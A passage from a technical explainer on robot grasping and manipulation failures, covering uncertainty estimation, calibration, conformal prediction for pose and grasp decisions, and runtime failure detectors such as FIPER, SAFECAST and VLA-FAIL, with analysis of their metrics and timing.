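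A search in simulation varies only the settings its designers included, and the ten in VLATest don't cover oil on a part, a worn fingertip or a loose camera cable. Simulators also simplify contact, where a tenth of a millimetre can decide the outcome. A search can therefore find failures that would never happen in the plant and miss some that will. Because it is designed to pick hard scenes, its failure rate doesn't indicate how often failures will occur in the plant.

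### How far is "unpredictable" the right word?

For a large fleet in stable conditions, the failure rate is quite predictable. If Robin misses 2.23% of its picks, as it did with its older software in Amazon's large trial, and the picks are independent, the next 1,000 will probably include between 13 and 31 misses. Engineers can also predict many kinds of failure without being able to say when the next one will occur:

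| Failure | What engineers can predict | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| An item slips | Heavy, smooth and oily items will slip more often | Which of several identical-looking boxes is too heavy |
| A finger hits a part | Shiny parts and small clearances raise the risk | Which pose estimate is wrong |
| The robot handles the wrong object | A policy is at risk if its training scenes all looked alike | Which cue it relies on, unless a test separates that cue from the task |
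| A policy keeps going after a mistake | It will rarely recover if the training data lack recoveries | When the first mistake will come |

The unknowns in the last column have different causes. The weight of a closed box isn't in the image, so no analysis of the network will reveal it. But engineers can look for a shortcut before the robot moves, because it is a property of the trained model.

Gerigk and colleagues show that it is possible to predict which models are more likely to follow a visual cue instead of their instruction. They gave each model images in which the cue contradicted the instruction, and measured whether its internal representation was closer to the one for the instructed task or the one for the task the cue suggested. Across 21 combinations of model and camera set-up in simulation, ranking by this measure gave nearly the same order as ranking by how often the models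 actually followed the cue, with a rank correlation of 0.83 out of a possible 1. The method requires someone to suspect the cue beforehand and prepare the images.

Engineers could anticipate the types of most failures in the table and often measure how often they occur, so "unpredictable" is too strong a word for them. The word fits better when nobody has varied the cause in a test or recorded it in use, because then even the kind of failure is unknown until it happens.

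## How can a robot tell that its perception or grasp is unreliable?

Engineers can often predict how frequently a pose network will be wrong, but not on which parts. Uncertainty estimation gives each output a number that should be high when the output is likely to be wrong. When it is high, the robot can look again or leave the part alone. Most networks already give each detection or grasp a confidence score, but that score can be high even when the output is wrong.

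### Why a wrong answer can get a high score

A network that sorts objects into types first computes a number *z* for each type. A formula called softmax then turns these numbers into scores that add up to one. With two types, the score of the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the two numbers matters, so a sheet of cardboard gets a high score as a bracket if it looks slightly more like a bracket than like the alternative, even if it looks like neither.

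The problem can get worse as inputs become less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studied networks built from a common component, the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Far enough from the training data, these networks behave like a single straight-line function, so the difference between *z*₁ and *z*₂ usually keeps growing with distance. A difference of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a difference of 6 gives 0.998. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that scores for images can't rise without limit, because pixel values have a limited range. They can still be high enough to pass any threshold an engineer would choose.

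A score may also measure something other than success. OpenVLA, for example, assigns a probability to each component of its next motion. Training makes these probabilities reflect which motion the recorded demonstrator would make next, so a link to success is plausible but not guaranteed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested whether their average predicts the outcome of the task.

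### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so that nine in ten predictions made at 90% are right. To check this, evaluators sort predictions into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

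In a hypothetical set of 100 grasps, 60 have an average confidence score of 0.95, but only 48 of them succeed (80%). The other 40 have an average score of 0.60, and 26 succeed (65%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and success rate, weighted by each group's share of the grasps. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Real grasp networks can do much worse. In *ActiveGrasp*, Lei, Jiang and Daniilidis (2025) ran 400 simulated grasp attempts with each of several systems. The ECE was between 0.28 and 0.40 for five uncalibrated systems, and between 0.02 and 0.07 for a network they trained on both failed and successful grasps. Platt scaling takes less work. It leaves the network unchanged and fits an S-shaped curve that converts its scores into observed success rates. Zollo and Zemel found that their policies were overconfident about some components of a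 motion and underconfident about others, so they fitted a separate curve for each component.

A calibrated score may not help a robot tell good grasps from bad ones. If 80% of grasps succeed and a model gives every grasp a score of 0.8, its ECE is zero, even though every grasp gets the same score. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, does reflect this weakness. It is 0.16 for this model and 0 for a model that gives every success a 1 and every failure a 0. A single Platt curve can't turn the first model into the second, because it changes the scores without changing how the grasps are ranked.

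It also helps to know the source of the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, as with the cardboard sheet, comes from too little knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation, such as the unknown weight of a closed box, and more photographs of closed boxes won't reduce it. *An Autonomous Adaptive Learning System for Robotic Grasping in the Circular Factory* (2026) argues that a robot handling worn or damaged parts has to distinguish the two. Otherwise, it may keep collecting examples to learn something its camera can't detect.

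### Repeated predictions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step. If the software leaves dropout on while the robot works, every run on the same image gives a slightly different answer, and the spread of 20 answers, for example, indicates how uncertain the network is. This requires only one trained network, but up to 20 times the computing time per decision. *Automated C-Arm Positioning via Conformal Landmark Localization* (2025) uses the method for a medical X-ray machine, where the spread sets the size of the region that should contain a point on the patient's body. All 20 versions of the network use the same trained weights and so share most of their errors, which the spread does not reveal. The spread also depends on how many units the engineer chose to switch off.

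An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. Their answers tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere, so disagreement mainly measures epistemic uncertainty. But training time, storage and computing time grow with the number of networks, which is a serious obstacle for large policies.

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates, without training more copies of a policy, how much its motion would vary if the weights in its last layer took other values that fit the training data about equally well. For SmolVLA, a small VLA model, this takes 75 MB of storage, compared with 1.2 GB for a second copy of the policy. The paper's two versions of the method and five rival methods took between 0.5 and 11 seconds per decision on a data-centre graphics processor. That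 might be acceptable once per pick, but it is too slow for a policy that has to react while the arm is moving.

### When every network makes the same mistake

Five pose networks have all learned from the same artificial images, none of which contain the reflections on a polished bracket. The bracket lies flat, but the networks estimate its tilt at 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 degrees. For any set of *M* estimates $\hat\theta_m$ with average $\bar\theta$ and true value *θ*,

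$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\hat\theta_m - \theta)^2 = (\bar\theta - \theta)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\hat\theta_m - \bar\theta)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error, here 9.02. The shared error contributes 9.00 of this and the disagreement only 0.02. The robot can measure only the disagreement, because it doesn't have the true value, so it would report a spread of 0.14 degrees for estimates that are off by 3 degrees.

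Using different network designs helps only if they have different weaknesses. *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception* (Joyce, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares three pose estimators with different designs, but none uses depth measurements. Distance from the camera is therefore the least accurate part of each position estimate, and all three could misjudge it in the same direction.

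Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found a similar problem in the robot policy π0.5. They gave it ten simulated tabletop tasks with specific, ordinary or vague instructions. Success fell as the wording became vaguer, but the uncertainty estimates hardly changed with any method they tried. They attribute this to feature collapse, in which the earlier layers discard information that isn't needed to produce a motion. If information about the instruction's vagueness is lost before the last layer, no choice of weights in that layer can recover it. When they also gave the last layer the policy's internal representations of the image and instruction, the uncertainty estimates rose with vagueness for all but one method.

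### Distance from the training data

Another approach checks whether the input resembles the training data, rather than whether several answers agree. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses random network distillation, which needs two extra networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but repeatable. The second learns to copy those outputs on observations from successful rollouts. While the robot is working, both networks process each new observation. Their outputs are close if the observation resembles those the second network was trained on, and usually differ more if it doesn't.

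This takes little computation, because both networks reuse the part of the policy that processes images, and each needs to run only once. Römer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the method outperformed ensembles and dropout. Its weakness is that it detects only unfamiliarity, so it may raise an alarm over a new tablecloth that the policy can cope with, and may miss a familiar-looking box that is too heavy to lift. Römer and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only if the policy's proposed motions are also unusually varied, with thresholds that change during a rollout. *VLAConf* (2026) instead measures how closely a situation resembles successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to convert that measure into a probability of success.

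### Networks that predict their own error

A network can also output an expected error *σ* alongside its estimate *μ*. A common training loss for this is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

where *y* is the true value. A small *σ* makes the first term large if the estimate is wrong, and a large *σ* increases the second term. For images on which the typical error is 5 mm, the loss is lowest when *σ* is 5 mm. The extra output costs almost nothing to compute and mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, such as the larger errors on shiny parts.

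Evidential networks extend this idea to epistemic uncertainty. In *MS-MEM* (2026), a network outputs two numbers, *α* and *β*, for each possible grasp, which act like counts of past successes and failures. With *α* = 9 and *β* = 1, the estimated chance of success is 90%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With *α* = 90 and *β* = 10, the estimate is still 90%, but the standard deviation is 3 points. The network predicts these numbers from the image instead of counting real grasps, so they can be as wrong as any other output when the image is unlike the training data.

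### Where to set the threshold

These methods produce a score but don't determine how high it must be before the robot should stop. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past cases so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate *δ*.

Engineers first collect *n* cases in which nothing went wrong, calculate the uncertainty score for each and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If the next good case comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the *n* + 1 positions among the others. The threshold is the score with rank

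$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The new score is at or below the threshold with a probability of at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *δ*.

With 19 past cases and an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th-lowest past score. A new good case triggers a false alarm only if its score ranks 19th or 20th when added to the 19 past scores, and the probability of that is 2/20, or 10%.

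With ten past cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, *k* = 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to 11, but there are only ten scores. Even if the threshold is the highest of the ten, a new good case has a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding it, so no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9.1%. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) handles this by adding an infinite score to the list. The threshold then becomes infinite, and the alarm never sounds. A finite threshold requires at least 99 past cases for a 1% limit and at least 999 for a 0.1% limit.

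The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the past and new cases carries no information. In practice, new cases have to resemble the past ones. If engineers calibrated with dry parts and the next delivery is oily, the guarantee no longer holds. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, add that frames from a single video usually violate the assumption too, because neighbouring frames are similar.

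The 10% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so the true rate for any one set may be higher or lower. With 19 cases, nine sets in ten will give a true rate between about 2% and 23%. With 200 cases, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%.

Conformal prediction limits false alarms but not missed errors. How many errors an alarm catches depends on how well the uncertainty score separates good cases from bad ones. If the score were a random number, the threshold would still keep false alarms at 10%, but it would catch only about 10% of the errors.

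### Regions for an object's pose

The same rule can produce a region instead of an alarm. If engineers have measured 19 position errors and the 18th-smallest is 4 mm, a circle with a 4 mm radius around the next estimate has at least a 90% chance of containing the true position.

For a full pose, Yang and Pavone start with keypoints, which are distinctive points on an object that a network locates in the image. For each keypoint, the network predicts the most likely pixel and gives a probability *p*. In each calibration image, Yang and Pavone multiply each keypoint's error by its *p* and keep the largest result. The conformal rule turns these values into a threshold *τ*, and each keypoint in a new image gets a circle of radius *τ*/*p*. The pose region contains all poses that place every keypoint inside its circle.

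After calibration on 200 images of partly hidden household objects, the regions contained the true pose about 90% of the time, as intended. The test set included the calibration images, which may have improved the result slightly. Some regions were too large to be useful. In the worst cases, the orientation could be off by 180 degrees, so the region excluded no orientation. Calculating how far the true pose might be from the estimate took about eight seconds per image.

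In *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025) computed a faster but looser bound in 39 milliseconds by enclosing the possible poses in an ellipsoid. They calibrated each keypoint separately, which weakens the guarantee. If ten keypoints each lie in their regions 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten do so only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In the experiments, the exact pose regions contained the true pose in 57 to 73% of images. The ellipsoids contained it in 87 to 91%, but only because they are larger, and Shaikewitz and colleagues call the closeness to 90% a coincidence. The ellipsoids also don't capture symmetry, so they can't represent a bracket that might be either way round.

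In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) tested Yang and Pavone's method on images that don't resemble the calibration images. They trained and calibrated a network on artificial images of a spacecraft, then tested it on photographs of a model. Regions meant to contain the true pose 90% of the time did so 80.4% of the time in soft light and 66.0% in harsh light. Bin-picking networks that learn from artificial images face a similar gap between those images and real ones.

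Some of these errors were detectable because no pose fitted all the circles, which left the region empty. But in 8.0% of the soft-light images and 18.1% of the harsh-light ones, the region looked normal and didn't contain the true pose. Chenni and colleagues then used another network to make the calibration images look like the photographs. This raised coverage to between 92 and 94% and reduced the undetected errors to about 3%, but the regions had to be much larger. In two example images, the typical circle radius rose from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

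### From pose uncertainty to a choice of grasp

A pose error matters only if it makes the grasp fail. Joyce and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict a grasp's outcome from the differences between three pose estimates, one used to guide the grasp and two used to check it. They obtained the outcomes for training by simulating about 3,000 grasps with each of two grippers.

| Method | Correct predictions, two-finger gripper | Correct predictions, adaptive hand |
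|---|---|---|
| Threshold on overall disagreement | 79.7% | 85.8% |
| Network trained on all objects | 88.8% | 91.3% |

For comparison, always guessing each object's more common outcome would be right about 75% of the time with the gripper and 80% with the hand, based on the success rates Joyce and colleagues report for each object. Plain disagreement adds only about five percentage points to this. The network adds more, probably because it receives the direction of each difference as well as its size. Its results are somewhat inflated because Joyce and colleagues chose the version of each network that did best on the test data.

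Sarowar and Kim (2026), in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, use uncertainty about an object's pose to choose a better grasp. They recorded the errors of FoundationPose, an accurate estimator that returns a single pose with no uncertainty estimate, on 8,942 images with known poses. For each new image, their software finds the 64 most similar recorded images of the same object. Similarity depends on measures such as how well the CAD model fits the depth points and how much of the depth image is missing. The software randomly draws 16 of the 64 errors and applies each to the new estimate to produce 16 possible poses. It then simulates 16 candidate grasps at every pose under four combinations of friction, mass and balance, and selects the grasp with the highest average success.

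For the 400 mm bracket described earlier, a grasp at the end might score perfectly at the estimated pose but fail at 7 of the 16 possible poses, while a grasp near the middle fails at only one. The usual planner may choose the end, but a planner that averages each grasp's score over all 16 poses will choose the middle.

The table shows how often the chosen grasps succeeded. The images were real but the grasps were simulated.

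| Pose given to the planner | Ordinary images | Quarter with the highest scores | Heavily hidden objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 79.1% | 90.2% | 68.3% |
| 16 possible poses | 85.9% | 98.8% | 75.0% |
| True pose | 85.6% | 98.4% | 78.4% |

FoundationPose passed the standard accuracy test on 99.7% of the ordinary images, so the test was almost useless for predicting which grasps would fail. On those images, the 16 poses compensated for the missing true pose. An ensemble of five networks that scored grasps directly, without a CAD model, succeeded 70.5% of the time, and about 6% of the quarter of grasps it scored highest still failed.

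Part of the improvement comes from simulating varied physics rather than from knowing the estimator's errors. Success rose to 81.4% when the planner ran the same number of simulations at the single estimated pose and varied only the physics. It reached 84.9% with errors drawn from a simple bell curve of the right width, so even a rough idea of the error helps a lot. The full method takes 10.3 seconds of processor time per scene, compared with 0.7 for the single estimate, although a computer can run the simulations in parallel. It also needs images with known poses, but errors recorded on other objects worked almost as well (85.4%).

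### Grasp, look again or refuse

A robot that can estimate its chance of success can skip grasps that are likely to fail. Sarowar and Kim use the conformal rule to decide which grasps to attempt. A grasp with a predicted success probability *p* gets a score of 1 − *p* for "success" and *p* for "failure". They set a threshold from past grasps, and the robot acts only if the score for success is at or below the threshold and the score for failure is above it. With a threshold of 0.3, it would attempt grasps with a *p* of at least 0.7.

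With *δ* = 0.1 and the 16 possible poses, the rule approved 84.9% of scenes, and 97.2% of those grasps succeeded. With the single pose estimate, it approved almost as many, but only 90.4% succeeded. In 1,000 scenes, the robot with 16 poses would refuse 151, avoiding about 117 failures and giving up about 34 grasps that would have worked. That trade is worthwhile if a failure may break something, but not if it only wastes a few seconds. The 97.2% was measured, not guaranteed, because conformal prediction's guarantee holds on average over all scenes and not for the subset that the robot chooses to attempt.

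*UNCLE-Grasp* (2026) describes a robot that picks strawberries behind leaves, ranks possible grasps cautiously, and can refuse to attempt one. It ranks them by a lower confidence bound, which is the average predicted quality minus a multiple of the spread in the predictions. If one grasp averages 0.85 with a spread of 0.15 and another averages 0.80 with a spread of 0.03, subtracting the spread once gives 0.70 and 0.77, so the robot chooses the second. With about 70% of the fruit hidden by real leaves, success on a physical robot rose from 36.7% to 51.7%. Part of this gain may come from skipping the hardest fruit, and almost half the grasps still failed.

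Taking another image can help if the uncertainty comes from the viewpoint. *SE(3)-PoseFlow* (2025) describes a robot that moves its camera to the view expected to best distinguish the remaining possible poses, such as the two orientations of a nearly symmetric part. In simulation, Lei and colleagues raised grasp success from 74.25% with randomly chosen views to 79.0% with views chosen to reduce uncertainty about the grasp. Eight extra random views achieved 76.5%. With 400 attempts per method, some of these differences could be due to chance. Sarowar and Kim found that adding a second view in the least certain 22% of scenes raised overall success by only 0.4 percentage points, even though they gave the software the exact camera movement.

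A pose region makes the three options concrete. The gripper has 5 mm of clearance on each side of the 400 mm bracket. Suppose the region allows a sideways position error of up to *e* and a rotation error of up to *θ*. Ignoring tilt, a grasp at distance *r* from the centre is safe for every pose in the region if

$$e + 2r\sin(\theta/2) < 5\text{ mm}$$

With *e* = 3 mm and *θ* = 2 degrees, the left side is 4.7 mm for a grasp 50 mm from the centre, so the robot can grasp there. At the end of the bracket, 200 mm from the centre, it is 10 mm, which is too large for a grasp there. If other parts block the middle, the robot should look again. If the second view reduces the region to 2 mm and 0.8 degrees, the left side at the end falls to 4.8 mm and the robot can grasp there. If the region doesn't shrink, the robot should leave the bracket, try another part or call a person.

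The second look can also weaken the guarantee. If each region misses the true pose in up to 10% of cases, and the robot uses whichever region permits a grasp, it could rely on a wrong region up to 20% of the time. Engineers can keep the total within 10% by limiting each region's error rate to 5%, but this makes both regions larger, so the robot will refuse to grasp more often.

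## Can a monitor warn of a failure before damage occurs?

A modular system can check a grasp once, before the arm moves, but a policy keeps choosing new motions throughout a rollout, so any check has to run while the arm is moving. A failure detector is a program that monitors the robot during this time and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely or has already begun. The alarm can prevent damage only if it comes early enough for the arm to stop, and false alarms have to be rare enough that operators leave the detector on.

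### What failure detectors measure

To warn of a failure before it happens, a detector measures signs that tend to precede it. One sign is an unfamiliar observation, such as an object of an unusual size or a gripper position that never occurred in successful rollouts.

A monitor can also look for signs of failure in the policy's proposed motions. Many policies start each action chunk from random numbers, so software can generate several chunks from the same image and check whether they agree. It can also compare successive chunks. If a policy plans 50 motions but carries out only 25 before planning again, the unused half of the old chunk covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. Large differences suggest that the policy has no stable plan. Agia compares successive chunks to detect erratic behaviour. A robot can also behave consistently but fail to advance the task, so Agia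 adds a vision-language model to check for progress.

Some detectors use the policy's internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute in turning an image into a motion. Others instead track relations between objects, such as whether the cup is above the bowl when the robot starts to pour.

### FIPER combines two scores

FIPER, the detector developed by Römer and colleagues, needs no examples of failure. Its observation score comes from random network distillation, the method described earlier in which one network learns to copy another on familiar observations. FIPER applies the method to the policy's compressed representation of the image, so the score should respond mainly to differences that affect the policy.

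Its action score measures how scattered the proposed motions are. Variance would be misleading here, because a task often has several good solutions. FIPER uses entropy instead:

$$E = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of proposals that fall into bin *b*. Suppose a policy proposes 32 motions, and software sorts their gripper positions into eight bins from left to right. If the robot could pick up either of two objects, half the proposals might fall into the leftmost bin and half into the rightmost. The entropy is then 1 bit. If four proposals fall into each bin, the entropy is 3 bits, although the variance is less than half as large. FIPER calculates the entropy for each future step in the chunk and adds up the results.

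Successful rollouts also contain odd images and moments of hesitation. FIPER therefore adds up each score *s* over a sliding window of the last *w* decisions:

$$\eta_t = s_t + s_{t-1} + \dots + s_{t-w+1}$$

The monitor raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. When Römer and colleagues used only the latest score, their detectors flagged most of the successful rollouts. Adding up all scores since the start of a rollout could improve accuracy, but the alarms came much later. They found that this improvement came mostly from failed rollouts lasting longer, which doesn't help to warn of a failure in advance.

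Researchers tested FIPER in five environments. In simulation, the robot pushed blocks into boxes of the same colour, stacked three blocks, or pushed a T-shaped object into position. One real robot folded a rope into a pretzel, and another pushed a chair to a target. To provoke failures, the researchers varied conditions such as block size or the rope's starting shape. They set the thresholds from 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one.

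On average, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successes. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 78%. It ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. When Römer and colleagues let either score alone trigger the alarm, the detector caught nearly all failures but raised false alarms in 95% of successes.

### What FIPER's guarantee covers

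FIPER sets its thresholds with conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures. The 91% result lacks even this guarantee because FIPER calculates its threshold separately for each moment of a rollout, so a successful rollout has more chances to trigger a false alarm the longer it runs. With thresholds that limit false alarms over the whole rollout, FIPER detected 72% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successes.

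That is still a false-alarm rate of 16%, although Römer and colleagues averaged their results over limits between 1% and 10%. The rate is probably higher than the limits because some successful test rollouts ran under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The calibration sets were also small. Ten past rollouts can guarantee a rate of 9.1% at best, as calculated earlier, so nine of the ten limits could not be guaranteed for the two real tasks. Römer and colleagues also trained the observation score on the same rollouts they used for calibration, and they acknowledge that a rigorous guarantee requires separate ones.

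### Detectors that use internal activations

SAFE, a 2025 failure detector for VLA models, learns from rollouts labelled as successes or failures. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) explains that at every step, a small network takes the activations from just before the policy's last layer and estimates the risk that the rollout will fail. Conformal prediction then sets a threshold that changes over time.

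To bring the calibration rollouts closer to the conditions in use, Rajaprakash and colleagues add rollouts with small deliberate changes, such as an extra object on the table or a reworded instruction, to both training and calibration. But when they also added changes in lighting and table texture, further rewordings, and instructions *not* to do the task, the detector generally did worse than with extra objects and simple rewordings alone.

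Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, also use last-layer activations but need no failures. They run the policy once over its training data and record the average activations *μ* and their covariance Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. In use, the software measures how far the current activations *f* are from the average:

$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

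If a single activation averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 9. Different starting random numbers would also change the activations, so VLA-FAIL uses the same starting numbers every time.

Its other score measures how much successive action chunks disagree where they overlap, divided by the distance the gripper moves in that overlap. It divides by distance because the same error matters more in slow, precise work. A disagreement of 1 cm scores 0.5 if the gripper moves 2 cm and 0.05 if it moves 20 cm. Either score can trigger the alarm. Seligmann and colleagues found that comparing chunks works well when a failing robot moves jerkily, while checking for unusual activations works better when it repeats the same useless action.

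Tests of VLA-FAIL covered two policies on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts for each. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and, for a random detector, equals the share of rollouts that failed. VLA-FAIL scored between 0.63 and 1.00. Combining the scores didn't always help. With the π0.5 policy on a kitchen task, the comparison of chunks scored 0.99 alone but 0.74 when combined with the other scores.

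Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss failures in which a policy confidently does the wrong thing, for example by stopping early or ignoring its instruction, while its activations stay normal and its motions consistent. The robot in the shortcut experiments by Gerigk and colleagues often ignored its instruction in this way.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested whether CoMP, their method for estimating how much a motion would change under other plausible network weights, can predict failure. They used the policy π0.5 on nine simulated tasks that it completes 30 to 70% of the time. CoMP was 79% accurate, the best result among methods that need only one trained policy. They haven't tested it as a failure detector on a real robot.

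### A detector that tracks relations between objects

*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) measures what happens to the objects. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model uses successful demonstrations to identify which pairs of things matter at each stage. For pouring, the gripper and cup matter first, then the cup and bowl. Smaller networks are trained to reproduce these results, so the slow model doesn't have to run during the task. A separate novelty detector for each pair compares its 3D points with those from successful demonstrations at the same stage. RAFAIL raises an alarm only if a pair looks unusual and matters at that moment.

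In three tasks on a real UR10e arm, RAFAIL caught 79 of 135 failures (59%) and raised false alarms in 5 of 43 successful runs (12%). Without the judgement of what matters, the detector caught 86% of failures but also flagged 70% of successful runs.

Schneider and colleagues also tried FIPER on these rollouts, and it detected only 4% or 10% of the failures, depending on how they condensed the policy's activations. Its action score alone detected 47%, and its observation score 38% or 56%, so the two were rarely high at the same time. The comparison may be unfair to FIPER, because the policy had no compact representation of the image for it to use, and the calibration data came from people operating the arm rather than from the policy's own successes. But it shows that a detection rate measured with one policy and set of tasks may not carry over to another.

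Schneider and colleagues expect RAFAIL to miss some problems too, including small position errors and contact forces that don't visibly move anything. Either could damage a part.

### When guessing "failure" every time scores best

In one of Rajaprakash and colleagues' tests, on a real arm controlled by the policy π0, a rule that labels every rollout a failure scored better than all their detectors. The measure was F1:

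$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of failures caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of failures missed. Guessing "failure" every time scored 0.73, higher than the best combination of detector and threshold, which scored 0.67. SAFE averaged 0.41 over the thresholds tested, and the full SAFECAST method averaged 0.54.

This result reflects the F1 metric as much as the detectors. A score of 0.73 for constant guessing implies that about 58% of the test rollouts failed. F1 gives no credit for correctly staying silent during a successful rollout, so a constant alarm scores well when failures are this common. A detector that caught 25 of 58 failures and raised three false alarms in 42 successes would have an F1 of only 0.58, but its alarms would be useful. With a constant alarm, a robot that stops at every alarm would never finish a task. The detectors'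 low scores therefore show that they missed many failures or raised many false alarms, but don't prove that they learned nothing.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The curve normally covers every threshold, and a random score gives an area of 0.5. They calculated the area only over the thresholds they tested, so constant guessing scores zero because it gives a single point with no area under it.

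On the same real-robot test, SAFE scored 0.26 and SAFECAST 0.38. These scores can't be compared with the usual chance level of 0.5 because they measure the area under only the part of the ROC curve that the tested thresholds cover. If no tested threshold flags more than half of the successes, even a perfect ranking can't score above 0.5. Looser thresholds, which allow more false alarms, cover more of the curve and can increase the area, so they may account for part of SAFECAST's advantage.

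SAFECAST performed better with π0-FAST, another policy on the same real arm. Its average F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant guessing and 0.75 for SAFE. In simulation, both detectors beat constant guessing with both policies tested.

### How many alarms are true?

Most test sets contain far more failures than would be acceptable in a factory, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. Suppose a robot makes 1,200 attempts and 100 fail. At its best-known rates, FIPER would catch 91 of the failures but also flag 35% of the 1,100 successes, producing 385 false alarms. Only 91 of its 476 alarms, or about one in five, would be correct.

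The table applies the results for four versions of FIPER to the same 1,200 attempts.

| Rule and threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, limit over the whole rollout | 72 | 176 | 29% |
| Both scores, separate limit at each moment | 91 | 385 | 19% |
| Either score, one constant limit | 93 | 627 | 13% |
| Either score, separate limit at each moment | 100 | 1,045 | 9% |

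If the detector raised an alarm on every attempt, 8% of the alarms would be correct, so the version in the last row is hardly better than no detector. Moving from the first row to the second catches 19 more failures but adds 209 false alarms, or 11 for each extra failure caught. That could be worthwhile if a failure may break an expensive part and a false alarm delays work by a few seconds, but it makes little sense if most failures only mean another try.

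The share of true alarms falls further as the robot fails less often. The robot in the earlier example fails on about 38 of the 960 brackets it handles per shift. At the rates in the second row, FIPER would detect 35 of these failures and raise about 323 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be true. If only a few of those failures would cause damage, almost none of the alarms would prevent it.

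These figures may be too pessimistic for a stable factory. Römer and colleagues deliberately changed the conditions in their tests, and a detector is more likely to flag a success as a failure in an unfamiliar scene. Engineers can easily measure this effect on site by running a detector silently for a week and counting its alarms.

### Can the arm stop in time?

An arm keeps moving while the software processes an image and while the brakes act. If it travels at speed *v*, reacts after a delay $t_d$ and then slows evenly to a stop over a time $t_b$, it covers

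$$d = v\,t_d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,t_b$$

A gripper moving at 1 m/s, with a 0.2-second delay followed by 0.3 seconds of braking, travels 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 m before it stops. An alarm that comes when the gripper is 10 cm from a shelf can't prevent the collision, and can reduce its force only if braking begins before contact.

The delay depends heavily on the detector. VLA-FAIL adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to policies that take 77 and 136 milliseconds per decision. CoMP takes 1.85 seconds with π0.5, and the fastest detector compared with it takes half a second. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers half a metre in half a second.

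Smoothing adds a delay that computing times don't include. VLA-FAIL updates its chunk-comparison score by keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the new one. After a sudden jump, the smoothed score takes seven updates to move halfway to its new level. If the policy plans twice a second, that is 3.5 seconds. FIPER's sliding window has a similar effect. Both methods suppress false alarms, so engineers can't simply remove them.

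The force peaks that Fan and colleagues recorded on contact were too brief to react to, so a detector has to find signs of trouble well before then.

The published tests don't show whether detectors warn before damage occurs, because they usually measure detection time against the length of the rollout. FIPER's alarms came on average after 30% of the maximum length, or 47% with thresholds that carry the guarantee. In a task with a 60-second limit, that is 18 or 28 seconds. An alarm at 18 seconds counts as early in the test, but it would come six seconds too late if the arm hit a shelf after 12 seconds. If a part slipped after 40 seconds, the same alarm would leave plenty of time.

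Seligmann and colleagues chose not to mark a moment of failure because a robot may retry several times, making any single moment arbitrary. Their measure of detection time counts a missed failure as detected at the end of the rollout. This suits tasks where failure only wastes time, but a robot may cause permanent damage long before the rollout ends.

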